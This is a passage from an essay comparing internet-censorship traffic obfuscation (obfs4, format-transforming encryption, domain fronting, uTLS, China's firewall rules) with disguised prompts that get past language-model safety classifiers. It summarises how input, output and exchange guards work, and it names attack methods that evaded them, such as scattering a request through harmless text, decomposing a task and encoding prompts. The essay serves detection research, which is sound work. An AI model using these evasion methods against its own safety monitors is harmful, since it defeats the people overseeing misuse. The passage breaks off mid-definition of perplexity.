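# Can imitation flaws expose attacks disguised to pass AI safety classifiers?

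## Disguised network traffic and disguised prompts

Network traffic obfuscation changes how internet traffic looks so that an automated inspector cannot tell what kind of traffic it is. Developers of tools for evading internet censorship adopted it around 2010, because governments had begun to block the tools as well as the websites people reached through them. An obfuscated connection may look like an ordinary visit to a web page, or it may not resemble any particular kind of traffic. Researchers have since measured which disguises a censor could detect and how much legitimate traffic the censor would block by mistake.

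Companies that run large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, face a similar detection problem. They screen prompts and answers with classifiers, programs that sort items into categories, and some users disguise harmful requests to get past the screening. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and describes attackers who keep testing the safeguards and looking for ways around them.

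The detector serves a censor when it inspects network traffic and a safety team when it inspects prompts, so the moral roles are reversed. But who runs a test doesn't affect whether it can tell a disguise from the real thing.

### How a censor inspects traffic

*Threat modeling and circumvention of Internet censorship* (Fifield, 2017) describes a censor as "a traffic classifier coupled with a blocking mechanism". The censor is usually a government that controls the internet service providers within its borders, so its equipment sits on the path between users and the outside world.

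Data crosses the internet in packets, and the easiest part of a packet for a censor to inspect is the numeric address of its destination, which can be compared with a list of blocked addresses. Users get around this with a proxy, a cooperating machine at an unlisted address that forwards their traffic. Censors responded with deep-packet inspection, which examines the contents of packets as well as their addresses. Encryption hides the message from this inspection, but *Network Traffic Obfuscation and Automated Internet Censorship* (Dixon, Ristenpart and Shrimpton, 2016) describes two cases in which governments recognised encrypted traffic without decrypting it. Both involved Tor, a network that relays traffic through several servers to conceal who is communicating with whom, and its use of TLS, the standard encryption of the web. China recognised Tor by the list of encryption methods that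 its software offered in its first message, a list unlike that of any other TLS program. Iran checked the expiry dates of the certificates with which servers identify themselves, because Tor's expired fairly soon, while most commercial ones were valid for years.

A censor can also see the sizes, directions and timing of packets, even when it can't read their contents. Khattak, Simon and Murdoch (2014), in *Systemization of Pluggable Transports for Censorship Resistance*, list these flow properties as evidence alongside addresses, contents and how a connection behaves when the censor drops, delays or injects packets. According to Wu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *obfsgen*, the most popular circumvention tools have converged on TLS and borrow their TLS code from ordinary browsers, so their bytes reveal little. Detection has therefore shifted to the shape of the traffic, mainly packet sizes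 and timing. China's national firewall began blocking TLS-based tools in 2022.

Censors usually don't block all TLS because their own countries depend on it. Researchers call the harm from mistaken blocking collateral damage, and Fifield insists that only harm felt by the censor counts. The usual example is GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It hosts circumvention software, but China has never blocked it for more than a few days, supposedly because the country's own programmers cannot work without it. Some censors tolerate more of this harm than others. Iran blocked TLS very broadly for a short time in February 2012, and some governments have temporarily shut down the internet altogether. A disguise therefore needs a valuable cover, meaning the allowed protocol that it imitates or uses, because even a flawless imitation fails if the censor is willing to block that protocol.

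### Randomising, mimicry and tunnelling

*Randomising* makes every byte look random, so that no known pattern can match. A widely deployed example is obfs4, which wraps a connection that already has its own encryption. The Tor Project's *obfs4 (The obfourscator)* says the aim is to stop third parties from identifying the protocol from message contents. The client and server must first agree on keys, a step in which ordinary encryption software would send recognisable data. An obfs4 client encodes its public key as a random-looking string and adds between 85 and 8,128 bytes of random padding, so the opening message has no fixed length or pattern. After that, the software encrypts everything, masks even the block-length fields, and varies packet sizes. Disguising the timing is optional because it slows the connection.

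All this works against a censor that blocks a list of forbidden protocols and allows everything else. It fails against one that allows only approved protocols because, as Dixon and colleagues point out, fully random traffic does not look like any real traffic.

*Mimicry* generates traffic that imitates an allowed protocol without being an instance of it. *Protocol Misidentification Made Easy with Format-Transforming Encryption* (Dyer, Coull and colleagues, 2013) introduced format-transforming encryption, which exploits how inspection equipment recognises protocols. Much of that equipment checks traffic against regular expressions, compact patterns that each describe a set of strings. The user picks such a pattern, say one for HTTP, the protocol that carries web pages. The software encrypts the message by standard means and treats the result as a whole number, *Y*. It then sends the string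 at position *Y* in a fixed ordering of all strings of a certain length that match the pattern. The recipient works out the string's position to recover *Y*, then decrypts the message. If *N* strings of that length match, each can carry log₂ *N* bits, rounded down.

The scheme is built so that everything it sends matches the pattern, so an inspector that checks only the pattern cannot detect it. Dyer and colleagues misled all six inspection systems they tried, including a commercial one that cost $8,000, using as little as 16% more bandwidth than conventional encryption. They also browsed censored websites and ran Tor from servers behind China's firewall.

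However, matching a protocol's pattern falls far short of implementing the protocol. A mimic may answer what looks like an HTTP request with another HTTP request, which no genuine web server does. An observable difference like this between a disguise and what it copies is an imitation flaw. Rosen, Parker and Malozemoff (2021) report in *Balboa* that some researchers have called mimicry "fundamentally flawed" because it has so many of these flaws. Of the five imitation systems that Fifield listed in 2017, only format-transforming encryption had seen substantial deployment.

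*Tunnelling* carries the hidden content inside a genuine instance of the cover. The Tor tool meek does this with domain fronting, which *Blocking-resistant communication through domain fronting* (Fifield, Lan and colleagues, 2015) describes. A request to a secure website names its destination in the open when the connection starts, and again inside the encryption. With meek, the open name is a permitted site on a large cloud service, and the encrypted name is a Tor relay on the same service. The cloud company's server decrypts the request and forwards it to the relay. The censor can see only a real TLS connection to a server belonging to, for example, Google or Amazon, so it must either let the traffic pass or block the whole domain.

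In April 2018 Google and Amazon, the companies that supplied the cover, did what the censor could not and changed their services so that fronting no longer worked on them.

Fifield doubts that mimicry and tunnelling are really separate, and treats tunnelling as higher-fidelity imitation. That is a fair description of the tools, but the distinction still helps show where a detector should look. Anything its developers failed to copy can expose a mimic. A tunnel runs the genuine software, so the clue may instead be unusual material passing through it. For example, Rosen and colleagues mention a tool that sends data through Skype calls, whose audio resembles a dial-up modem more than a person talking.

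### Guards around a language model

A guard is a classifier that screens a language model's inputs, outputs or both for harmful use. An input guard checks the prompt before the model answers, and an output guard checks the answer on its way to the user. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic built one of each. They wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and restricted kinds of content, had a language model generate training examples from it, and trained smaller models on the examples. After the model generates each token (a word or piece of a word), their output guard estimates whether the complete answer will be harmful, and the system cuts the answer off once the estimate passes a threshold. With both guards in place, the system refused over 95% of a set of attacks that were not in the classifiers' training data, compared with 14% without them.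 The guards required 23.7% more computation and raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points.

Further testing at Anthropic found two categories of attack that got past that design. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes both. In one, the attacker scatters pieces of a harmful request through a longer harmless text for the model to reassemble. In the other, the model phrases its answer so that it looks harmless without the prompt, which an output guard on its own does not receive. Cunningham and colleagues therefore replaced the pair of guards with an exchange classifier, which judges the answer together with its prompt. People paid to attack the older system found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries, compared with 2 in 226,000 for the exchange classifier. The rate per query fell by about half, though a count of two is too small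 to establish an exact ratio.

The exchange classifier also cost 50% more to run. To address this, Anthropic screened traffic in two stages. A cheaper classifier checks every exchange and passes the suspicious ones, about a tenth of traffic in one version, to a stronger classifier. Network filters used the same arrangement much earlier. Khattak and colleagues describe CleanFeed, a British system that diverted traffic bound for suspect addresses and examined the contents of only that traffic. In Anthropic's final system, the first stage is an activation probe, a small classifier that takes the model's internal state as input. The whole system flags 0.05% of production traffic.

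Some monitoring happens after the model has answered. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the model that held a conversation also rates the conversation's safety and assigns it a priority for human review. A false alarm at that point presumably takes up a reviewer's time but doesn't disturb the user, so the system can tolerate more of them.

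### How far the two fields correspond

Some attacks on language models use strings that look random to people, either because a program generated them or because the attacker encoded the request. These attacks correspond to randomising network traffic. The strings look different from everything on a list of forbidden requests, but also from almost everything ordinary users type.

Hiding a harmful request in harmless-looking prose corresponds to mimicry. The attacker imitates a permitted kind of text, such as fiction or a professional's question, and places in it a request that does not belong there. Tunnelling corresponds to making ordinary requests that serve a harmful aim. The clearest case is decomposition, in which someone splits a harmful task into requests that each look harmless. No single exchange need contain an imitation flaw, because none of them imitates anything, so any evidence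 must lie in the combination. Developers have begun to address this. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*, reports on a system, in public beta since November 2026, that looks for misuse spread across many requests while the conversations stay in the customer's own cloud.

The analogy between network traffic and prompts is loose in places, and one of the differences makes the guard's job harder. Network protocols have written specifications that a message can plainly violate, but no specification exists for a chemistry student's question. Genuine users contradict themselves, change the subject and paste in garbage, so a guard that treated every oddity as a flaw would flag a great many of them. This difference is somewhat smaller than it seems, because a censor that studies the size and timing of traffic has no specification either. Wu and colleagues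 observe that what counts as normal traffic depends on the network and the censor's position in it, and changes over time. The distinction between mimicry and tunnelling is also less clear in language than on a network, because the short story around a harmful request may be a real short story.

A guard has an advantage over a censor because its owner also runs the model that receives the disguised prompt. The two ends of an obfs4 connection share a secret and cooperate against the censor in the middle. A disguised prompt only works if the model can interpret it, and the owner can examine the model's answer, its internal workings and, where the company keeps it, the rest of the account's history. A censor can do none of this with an encrypted connection. The advantage is limited because guards tend to be smaller than the models they protect, and the larger model may be able to interpret a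 disguised prompt that the guard cannot.

Disguises can also have drawbacks for the attacker in both fields. Format-transforming encryption uses extra bandwidth, and disguised prompts get worse answers from the model. Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4, a model from 2025, a set of difficult science questions under two disguises, and its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. The gap between the two results worried them because it suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

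A company that runs a safety classifier inflicts the collateral damage on its own customers. In *The safety penalty*, Bianco (2026) complains that increasingly restrictive models hamper security teams while they respond to an attack. These teams' legitimate questions are bound to resemble an attacker's.

### What counts as detection

A detector's true-positive rate is the share of attacks that it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of legitimate items that it flags. Its precision is the share of flagged items that are attacks. The base rate is the share of all items that are attacks.

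Precision is the share of flagged conversations that a reviewer will find are real attacks, and it depends heavily on how common attacks are. If one exchange in ten thousand is an attack, a guard that catches every attack and wrongly flags 1% of legitimate exchanges will produce about a hundred false alarms for each attack it catches.

The self-assessment method of Zhang and colleagues flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%. Because the comparison is with another classifier, the 78% and 94% don't account for attacks disguised well enough to deceive both. The newest Anthropic guard flags 0.05% of traffic, including any attacks it correctly caught. Since attacks are rare, this figure is still a rough upper limit on the false-positive rate.

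Nobody knows how many false alarms censors will tolerate, and Dixon and colleagues count this among the main gaps in the field. There is some indication for guards, since Cunningham and colleagues write that the older system's false alarm rate of 0.38%, along with the computing power it needed, limited its use in practice. A guard that blocks answers therefore has to stay well below one false alarm in a hundred legitimate exchanges, while one that only queues conversations for review can have a higher rate.

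A detection method works only if a disguised attack differs from what it imitates in a way that a guard can detect without too many false alarms. The method fails if the guard can't detect any difference, or if too many innocent users show the same difference.

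## How censors could recognise imitated protocols

In *The Parrot is Dead* (2013), Houmansadr, Brubaker and Shmatikov found dozens of imitation flaws in three new circumvention systems. The systems disguised their traffic as Skype calls, internet phone calls or web browsing. The researchers called such systems parrots and concluded that mimicry itself was "fundamentally flawed", not just these three attempts at it.

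### The three systems and their censors

SkypeMorph disguised the connection between a Tor user and a bridge (a Tor relay at an unlisted address) as a Skype video call. Both ends first logged in to the real Skype and exchanged network addresses and encryption keys in text messages. The user's software then rang the bridge, dropped the call and closed Skype. After that, the two ends sent each other encrypted packets whose sizes and timing followed a recording of a real video call.

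StegoTorus spread one Tor session over several connections and offered two disguises. StegoTorus-Embed copied the packet sizes and timing of Skype, much as SkypeMorph did. StegoTorus-HTTP hid outgoing data in the addresses and cookies of web requests, and its server hid the replies in PDF, Flash and JavaScript files.

CensorSpoofer relied on people sending much less data than they receive when they browse the web. The user sent the address of a page by email or instant message, and the server returned the page inside what looked like an internet phone call. The server forged the sender's address on its packets, so the call seemed to come from an uninvolved machine, the dummy host. The user's software sent random data to the dummy host so that the call would appear to run in both directions.

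Houmansadr and colleagues classified censors by their methods and resources. A passive censor only watches. Active probing includes both "active" censors, which disturb existing connections, and "proactive" ones, which send their own test messages. As for resources, a local censor might control a single Wi-Fi access point. A state-level "oblivious" censor sees huge volumes of traffic but can examine only short pieces of it as they pass, while an "omniscient" one can store everything and analyse it later.

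SkypeMorph and CensorSpoofer claimed protection against omniscient censors using any method. StegoTorus's designers did not expect it to survive a targeted attack by a government. Most of the flaws were visible to much weaker censors, often to a local one watching a single connection.

### Twelve requirements for an imitation

Houmansadr and colleagues set out twelve requirements, which fall into four groups.

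| Group | Requirement | What the imitation has to reproduce |
|---|---|---|
| The whole protocol | Correctness | Behaviour that fits the protocol's specification |
| | Side protocols | Every accompanying channel, such as the control connection of a call |
| | Links within a session | Changes in one channel that follow changes in another |
| | Links to other protocols | Other traffic that a session sets off, such as address lookups for a web request |
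| Reactions | Errors | Replies to malformed or invalid messages |
| | Network conditions | Adjustments when packets go missing or arrive late |
| Typical traffic | Content | Headers, messages and file formats |
| | Patterns | Packet sizes, counts, timing and rates |
| | Users | Human habits, such as how many calls one person makes at a time |
| | Geography | Local versions of the software and the choice of nearby servers |
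| Software details | Implementation | The quirks and bugs of one version of one program |
| | Operating system | Consistent traces of a single operating system |

These requirements are harder to meet together than one at a time. A protocol's specification often leaves programmers to decide how to handle errors, so genuine web servers differ in their replies to a bad request. A fake server has to copy one program consistently, bugs included, rather than answer one bad request as Microsoft's software would and the next as Apache would. That program also has to be common where the user lives. Skype users in mainland China had a special version with built-in surveillance, so even a perfect copy of the ordinary version was likely to stand out there.

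### Failed copies of Skype

Internet providers and companies already had ways of recognising Skype on their networks. Houmansadr and colleagues used nine of these tests to check whether the imitations would pass as Skype, and reported the results under seven headings. SkypeMorph passed under three of the seven and StegoTorus-Embed under one. Both reproduced Skype's packet sizes and timing, which their designers had mainly focused on.

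They failed much simpler tests. A genuine Skype call sends sound and pictures over UDP, a fast delivery method that tolerates lost packets. At the same time, it sends control messages over a separate TCP connection, which resends whatever goes missing. Both imitations lacked the control connection and the unencrypted header that Skype puts on every UDP packet. A censor could check for either at full network speed, without storing anything.

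The sample recording of Skype traffic that came with each system was also a weakness. A censor could get it by downloading the software and then look for traffic that matched it exactly, which a real call would almost never do. Users could make their own recordings instead, but a censor with enough storage might then notice the same person's calls repeating packet for packet.

To explore whether better programming could have solved this, Houmansadr and his co-authors imagined improved versions, SkypeMorph+ and StegoTorus+, with all the missing messages and headers, freshly generated packet patterns and a dummy control connection carrying meaningless data. They then disturbed genuine Skype calls to see what the improved versions would have to imitate. When they dropped a few UDP packets, the control connection showed a burst of activity, probably because the two ends were renegotiating the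 quality of the call. When they closed the control connection, the call ended at once. Neither would happen with the dummy connection, because it had no relationship to the call.

Another test used Skype's supernodes, ordinary users' computers that relayed traffic for others. A censor could force its own Skype program to use a suspected machine as its supernode. A genuine supernode would relay the censor's calls, while an imitation would reject them because it had no Skype software.

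These results against dummy channels are strong, but the improved versions were hypothetical and had only the features their critics gave them. Someone could, in principle, have programmed a burst of control messages to follow lost packets. Houmansadr and colleagues thought it extremely difficult to imitate all of Skype's reactions convincingly, and Skype was proprietary, so nobody had the specification.

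### The fake web server and the forged phone call

The program that prepared StegoTorus-HTTP's PDF files left out the cross-reference table, which normally lists the position of each object in the file. StegoTorus's designers had assumed that checking whether files made sense would be too demanding for a censor, but a simple search could reveal the missing table. Adding a fake table would not help much, because a short script can compare the listed positions with the real ones.

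Houmansadr and colleagues also sent nine kinds of request to the StegoTorus server, using a standard tool for identifying web server software. Six got no response: an overlong request, a request for headers only, a request for the methods the server supported, an attempt to delete a page, a request using a made-up method and one resembling a known attack. Real servers answer all of these, if only with an error message. StegoTorus replied "200 OK", the code for success, to a request for a page that did not exist and to one that named a non-existent version of HTTP. Its reply to an ordinary request for a real page set one of the headers arbitrarily.

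The programmers of StegoTorus could have repaired much of this by putting a real web server behind the disguise. CensorSpoofer had a flaw that its programmers could not repair. It imitated calls that use SIP, a public standard for setting up internet phone calls, and typical SIP programs answer messages from anyone, even a call to a made-up user name. A censor could therefore call the address that a suspicious call seemed to come from. A genuine program would reply that it was ringing or busy, or that the user did not exist. CensorSpoofer did not reply, because the censor's message went to the dummy host and never reached the server that was really sending the packets.

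The designers' only solution was to forge the addresses of machines that actually ran SIP programs and would answer probes themselves. Houmansadr and his colleagues probed 10,000 random addresses and found no such machines, whereas CensorSpoofer's looser method of choosing dummy hosts had accepted 12.1% of those addresses. If the server imitated a more popular phone service, it still would not receive the probes. The lack of a reply is not conclusive evidence of imitation, however, since a firewall might also stop a genuine phone program from answering a stranger.

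### Is partial imitation worse than none?

Houmansadr and colleagues argued that a censor needs a fairly sophisticated analysis of several connections to recognise plain Tor by its traffic patterns, but can recognise SkypeMorph from a short look at one connection. SkypeMorph users might therefore be in more danger than people who used Tor with no disguise.

This argument is only partly convincing. Iran's check on the dates of Tor's certificates was simple and needed only one connection. A bad disguise is also dangerous only once the censor knows to look for it. Format-transforming encryption got Tor through China's firewall in the same year, although it was a very partial imitation. The argument is stronger where the censor punishes users as well as blocking them, because fake Skype traffic is hard to explain innocently.

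They advised running the real protocol and hiding the data inside it, for example in the sound of a genuine Skype call. At least one Tor developer reacted similarly. Kadianakis (2013), in *Research paper "The Parrot is Dead"*, wrote that the paper had made him "even more doubtful" about emulating a complicated protocol without using an existing implementation. He suggested a disguise with a real browser at one end and a real web server at the other. This approach, called tunnelling, has its own flaws.

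### Does one flaw suffice?

The case against mimicry is that an imitator has to get everything right, because a censor needs only a few mistakes to recognise it. Suppose an imitator meets each of the twelve requirements with probability 0.9, independently of the others. It then meets all twelve with probability 0.9¹², or about 28%. A censor that tests every requirement and blocks after a single failure would catch it the other 72% of the time.

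But the censor's false positives add up too. Suppose that each test wrongly flags just 0.2% of genuine sessions, again independently. Then 1 − 0.998¹², or about 2.4%, of genuine sessions would fail at least one of the twelve tests. On a national network, that would break an enormous number of calls. The same calculation applies to a guard that runs a dozen checks on every prompt, and 2.4% is about six times the increase in refusals that limited the use of Anthropic's older classifiers.

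The censor can instead wait for two failures before it blocks, which will often be worthwhile. On the same assumptions, it then catches 34% of the imitators, about half as many as before, but wrongly flags only 0.026% of genuine sessions, about a ninetieth as many as before.

Real flaws aren't independent, which helps the censor when the imitation is crude. SkypeMorph failed under four of the seven headings, largely because Skype was no longer running, so a censor that waited for a second flaw would still have detected it. False alarms can also occur together, since one congested link may cause a genuine call to fail several tests.

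A single flaw is enough to identify an imitation only if genuine traffic almost never shows it. A message that no real program could send meets that condition, but a missing message often doesn't, because messages also go missing in genuine traffic.

### What real censors did instead

Houmansadr and colleagues did not measure how often their tests would flag genuine traffic, though they did consider the harm in some cases. For example, they recommended closing the control connection only on calls already under suspicion, because closing it also cuts off genuine callers. Dixon and colleagues criticised the paper for not measuring false positives. They noted that later researchers found that some of the tests had a false-positive rate of 37% if a censor applied them naively, while others seemed to do little collateral damage. They also pointed out that none of the three systems was in use.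 The experiments showed flaws in research prototypes, and finished products might have been more or less vulnerable.

A further objection draws on *SoK* (2016), in which Tschantz, Afroz and colleagues compared the attacks that researchers had proposed with those that governments had carried out. They searched 747 of the Tor Project's blog posts and 13,337 entries in its bug tracker, from 2007 to 2015, and added reports about other tools.

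Where the method was known, censors had attacked either the way users obtained a tool or the first moments of a connection. They blocked Tor's website and the addresses of its relays. In 2012 Ethiopia, Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates all dropped connections in which the server's first reply chose one particular encryption method. Syria recognised an unusual step in the way Tor renegotiated its encryption. These checks were passive and needed few resources, and China added active probing to confirm its suspicions. None of the known attacks disturbed a connection in progress. Researchers had proposed 37 kinds of attack, and the five that worked that way all came from *The Parrot is Dead*.

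Tschantz and colleagues suggest a practical reason for this preference. Monitoring equipment misses packets when it can't keep up or when some of the traffic takes another route. If a censor is looking for a suspicious message and misses it, one forbidden connection gets through. If it is looking for the absence of a normal message, such as Skype's control traffic, a missed packet makes an innocent call look like an imitation. The censors in the survey used tests that fail by letting traffic through, while many of the proposed tests, including the one for the missing control channel, fail by blocking innocent users. A censor could wait longer or test again, but that takes storage and time.

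Houmansadr and his co-authors disagree with the survey less than it may seem. They predicted that real censors would look for telltale local details before trying elaborate statistics, and several of their tests look for such details. The survey also does not show that the more demanding tests would fail. Tschantz and colleagues acknowledge that systems like SkypeMorph had so little impact that no censor needed to attack them. The records are also patchy, since most concern Tor and many do not say how the block worked. A year later, Fifield concluded more generally that a model of a censor should describe its priorities and limited resources as well as its abilities.

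A flawed disguise may still be useful for a while. Iran recognised Tor's unusual certificate lifetime in September 2011, and Tor changed it to a less unusual one that was still fixed and easy to identify. Iran took about a year and a half to recognise the new one. It sometimes responded faster. In March 2013 it blocked most virtual private networks, another common way around censorship, and by early May users were complaining that the more sophisticated replacements had stopped working too. Tschantz and colleagues concluded that nobody knew how quickly censors generally respond, so nobody could say whether an easily built disguise with known weaknesses was worth deploying.

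### Copying a browser's first message

Developers kept using mimicry after 2013, but the version that spread was much narrower. China had recognised Tor by the unencrypted first message of a TLS connection, called the Client Hello. A program lists its encryption methods and optional features in this message, and the list serves as a fingerprint of the software. A circumvention tool that already uses TLS needs to imitate only the Client Hello and can then run real TLS.

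In *The use of TLS in Censorship Circumvention*, Frolov and Wustrow (2019) recorded the opening messages of more than 11 billion connections over nine months at the University of Colorado Boulder and compared them with the messages that circumvention tools sent. If a tool's fingerprint was rare on campus, a censor could presumably block it while blocking little other traffic.

The results were uneven. One fingerprint of Psiphon, a popular circumvention tool, matched a version of Google's Chrome browser that accounted for 8.76% of all connections. But Psiphon's imitations of old Android phones appeared fewer than 50 times in the dataset. Lantern, another circumvention tool, sent a message found in about 0.0003% of connections. The messaging app Signal tried to copy several common programs on Android, but the software library it used silently removed some of the listed encryption methods. Some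 of the resulting messages appeared nowhere in the data.

A genuine message can also give a tool away if it is too rare. The tunnelling tool meek used a real copy of the Firefox browser, so its opening message had no imitation flaw. But by 2016 its version of Firefox had fallen to 0.38% of desktop browsers, while a newer version had 10.69%. Cyberoam firewalls blocked the old version when it tried to reach the websites that meek used as cover. The developers updated meek, and within months another company's firewall had blocked it in the same way.

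Frolov and Wustrow wrote a software library called uTLS to make accurate copying easier. It extends the Go programming language's standard TLS library to give developers control over every field of the opening message. Developers can choose a ready-made imitation of a browser or go to the project's website and copy code for any fingerprint in the dataset. The library can also generate random fingerprints, or try several imitations in turn until one gets through. Go's ordinary code then handles the rest of the handshake, the exchange in which the two ends agree on their encryption.

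This hybrid design is risky because the copied message may offer an encryption method that Go's code can't perform. If the server picks that method, the connection visibly breaks. In August 2018, uTLS could support everything offered in the messages behind 5.9% of the recorded connections, or 37.3% if developers enabled some weaker methods. These figures overstate the danger, because the servers chose only 70 of the 522 encryption methods that clients offered. Developers who run their own servers can avoid the problem by ensuring that the server never picks an unsupported method.

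Censors and imitators both have to keep up with changes in browsers. Frolov and Wustrow calculated that a censor which approved every common fingerprint from one week and never updated its list would be blocking over half of all connections six months later. If an imitator never updates, the fingerprint it copies becomes steadily rarer.

Psiphon, Lantern and TapDance had adopted uTLS by August 2018. Fifield (2019) added it to meek in May 2019, in *Integrate uTLS as an option for TLS camouflage*. Mistakes had already turned up by then. In *Use uTLS for meek TLS camouflage in Tor Browser*, dcf (2019) reported a recently fixed bug in the second opening message, which a client sends if the server asks it to try again. Houmansadr and his co-authors had warned about this sort of error-handling flaw.

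More mismatches came to light in February 2026. Chrome states a preferred encryption method in two places in its opening message, and it chooses the same one for both according to the computer's hardware. NIST's *CVE-2026-27017 Detail*, an entry in the US government's catalogue of software vulnerabilities, explains that uTLS fixed its preference in one place and chose at random in the other. The affected messages therefore had a 50% chance of containing a combination that is impossible in Chrome. If uTLS chose afresh for each connection, a user who made ten connections had more than a 99.9% chance of sending that combination at least once. GitLab's *CVE-2026-26995* (2026) describes a separate mistake, in which the imitation of one form of Chrome 120's message lacked a padding field that the real browser included.

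The one-flaw argument works for flaws like the impossible combination, because a censor needs to see it only once and genuine Chrome users can't trigger it by accident. But the developers could remove it with a small correction to the code, whereas no such correction could have fixed CensorSpoofer's inability to see probes. Neither notice mentions a censor exploiting the mistakes.

But censors do use fingerprints of this kind. In October 2022, a developer at the Tor Project (2022) noted a working hypothesis that Iran was blocking Snowflake by the order of its encryption methods and the oldest version of TLS it would accept, and explained to users how to turn on uTLS in response. *Snowflake, a censorship circumvention system using temporary WebRTC proxies* (Bocovich, Breault and colleagues, 2024) describes how Snowflake passes traffic through short-lived proxies run by volunteers. It connects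 to them with WebRTC, the technology browsers use for video calls, which has its own version of the TLS handshake called DTLS. *Fingerprintability of WebRTC* (2016), summarised in Lantern's research collection, had warned that a program outside a browser would struggle to match all the details of WebRTC, including the name and 30-day lifetime on its certificates.

Russia blocked Snowflake by its DTLS fingerprint in May 2022 and began doing so again on 30 March 2026. According to Lantern (2026), almost all connections through standard proxies had been succeeding, and overnight almost all of them began to fail. Every failed connection in a sample recorded inside Russia had the same fingerprint, while a connection with a different fingerprint worked at full speed. On 16 April the Tor Project (2026) responded by turning on a combination of randomising and mimicry by default in its standalone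 proxy program. Proxies that volunteers ran inside a real browser did not need the update, because Russia had not blocked them.

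## Detecting traffic and prompts that look random

Randomising tools such as obfs4 and Shadowsocks, a proxy widely used in China, avoid the flaws of imitation by not imitating anything. But hardly any ordinary traffic is random from the first byte. Even TLS connections begin with a partly readable exchange.

On 6 November 2021, users in China reported that the national firewall had started blocking their Shadowsocks servers. *How the Great Firewall of China Detects and Blocks Fully Encrypted Traffic* (Wu, Sippe and colleagues, 2023) explains how the firewall recognised them. Since 2019 it had used the length and randomness of a connection's first packet to pick out suspicious servers, then sent them test messages to confirm. Researchers had tried a similar randomness test on campus traffic in 2015. The 2021 system skipped the confirmation and blocked connections based on the first packet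 alone.

### The exemption rules

The firewall did not need a definition of random traffic. It checked whether the first data packet from the user's computer resembled something ordinary, and blocked the connection if it did not. Wu and colleagues identified five properties, any one of which exempted a connection:

- The packet's bytes contained, on average, no more than 3.4 or at least 4.6 bits set to 1.
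- The first six bytes were all printable characters (unaccented letters, digits, spaces and common punctuation).
- More than half of all the bytes were printable.
- More than 20 printable bytes came in a row.
- The opening bytes matched TLS or HTTP.

This is a lenient form of blocking by default. The censor let through almost anything that contained a little readable text, whereas a strict one would allow only approved protocols.

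The first rule works because a byte has eight bits and encryption makes 0 and 1 equally likely, so encrypted bytes contain four 1s on average. The average for a packet of *n* bytes varies by chance, with a standard deviation of √(2/*n*). For 50 bytes that is 0.2, so the edges of the blocked band are three standard deviations from the mean. About 99.7% of random 50-byte packets therefore fall inside the band, as do practically all longer ones. Chrome's opening TLS message averaged only 1.56 1s per byte, because the browser pads it with zeros.

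Wu and colleagues found the rule by sending simple patterns through the firewall. They repeated each of the 256 possible bytes 100 times to see which messages triggered blocking. Forty did, all made from bytes with exactly four 1s in binary. There are 70 such bytes, and the 30 that got through were all printable characters, which pointed to the other rules. They then alternated a byte containing seven 1s with a byte containing one. The firewall allowed either byte alone but blocked the mixture, which averages four 1s per byte.

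To look for rules they had missed, they collected 442,928 different packet openings from traffic at the University of Colorado Boulder, using only connections their version of the rules would block. They added random data to each opening and sent it through the real firewall, which blocked all but one. The one that got through revealed another detail of the TLS exemption.

The Chinese firewall exempted plaintext in English but not in Chinese. Messages of 6 to 36 Chinese characters, in either of two common encodings, all triggered blocking. Wu and colleagues suggest that Chinese text may be rare in first packets, or too difficult to recognise efficiently.

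### How China limited the damage

The Boulder traffic also gave an estimate of collateral damage. The rules would have blocked about 0.6% of 1.7 billion connections over three months in 2022. Few of the flagged connections can have been randomised proxies, because the same opening bytes kept recurring, with one six-byte sequence starting 5% of them.

Proxies are rare on a national network, so most of the connections blocked at that rate would not be proxy traffic. China applied the rules much more narrowly. When Wu and colleagues sent random data to addresses around the world, 98% of the 5.5 million they could classify were unaffected. The affected ranges belonged to companies that rent out servers, where people tend to set up proxies.

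Even at those addresses, the firewall acted on only about 26% of the connections that broke the rules, apparently chosen at random. After each detection, it blocked that user from that server port for up to three minutes. This sampling affects innocent users less than proxy users. Someone who connects once has a 74% chance of getting through, but someone whose proxy opens ten connections has only a 5% chance (0.737¹⁰) of avoiding a block.

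An incident on 20 August 2025 gives some idea of the harm that blocking without exemptions can cause. For about 74 minutes, the firewall disrupted every connection on port 443, the standard port for secure websites. *Analysis of the GFW's Unconditional Port 443 Block on August 20, 2025* (Wu, 2025) reports "massive disruption" of connections between China and the rest of the world.

The exemption rules also needed little computing power. *Efficacy of Full-Packet Encryption in Mitigating Protocol Detection* (2024) argues that censors favour such rules because machine-learning classifiers might require expensive new equipment. Its own measurements weaken that argument, since a simple decision-tree classifier handled about 548,000 packets a second on one thread of a desktop processor.

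### Defeating the rules with a few bytes

Developers evaded the rules by imitating exempt traffic in only the first few bytes of each connection. In January 2022, several popular tools, including versions of Shadowsocks and V2Ray, added an option to do this. Six printable characters were enough, as were the first three bytes of a TLS message. The rest of each connection stayed random, and the servers needed no changes.

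A second method, in use from October 2022, adds enough 1s or 0s to move the average bit count out of the blocked band, then shuffles all the bits in an order the server can reverse. At worst, this makes the packet about 17.6% longer. Both methods still worked in February 2023. The developers of Outline, another proxy tool, said the number of servers reporting to them had doubled since they adopted the first method.

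These results count against the argument that partial imitation is worse than none. Three bytes of TLS are about as partial as an imitation can be, but for over a year the censor did not read the little further needed to find that there was no handshake. Wu and colleagues still call the added bytes a stopgap, because a censor could skip them and test the rest of the packet. As far as anyone knows, China never did. In later slides, Wu and colleagues date the end of this blocking to 15 March 2023, two days after the close of the parliamentary session that re-elected Xi Jinping as president. More recent work assumes fuller imitation. *CenShaper* (2026), which is about disguising packet sizes and timing, assumes that a proxy copies a browser's opening message with uTLS.

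### Perplexity

The closest equivalent of the bit count for prompts is perplexity, a measure of how predictable a text is to a language model. The model processes the text one token at a time and assigns each token a probability based on the tokens before it. Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, define the perplexity of a text *x* with *t* tokens as

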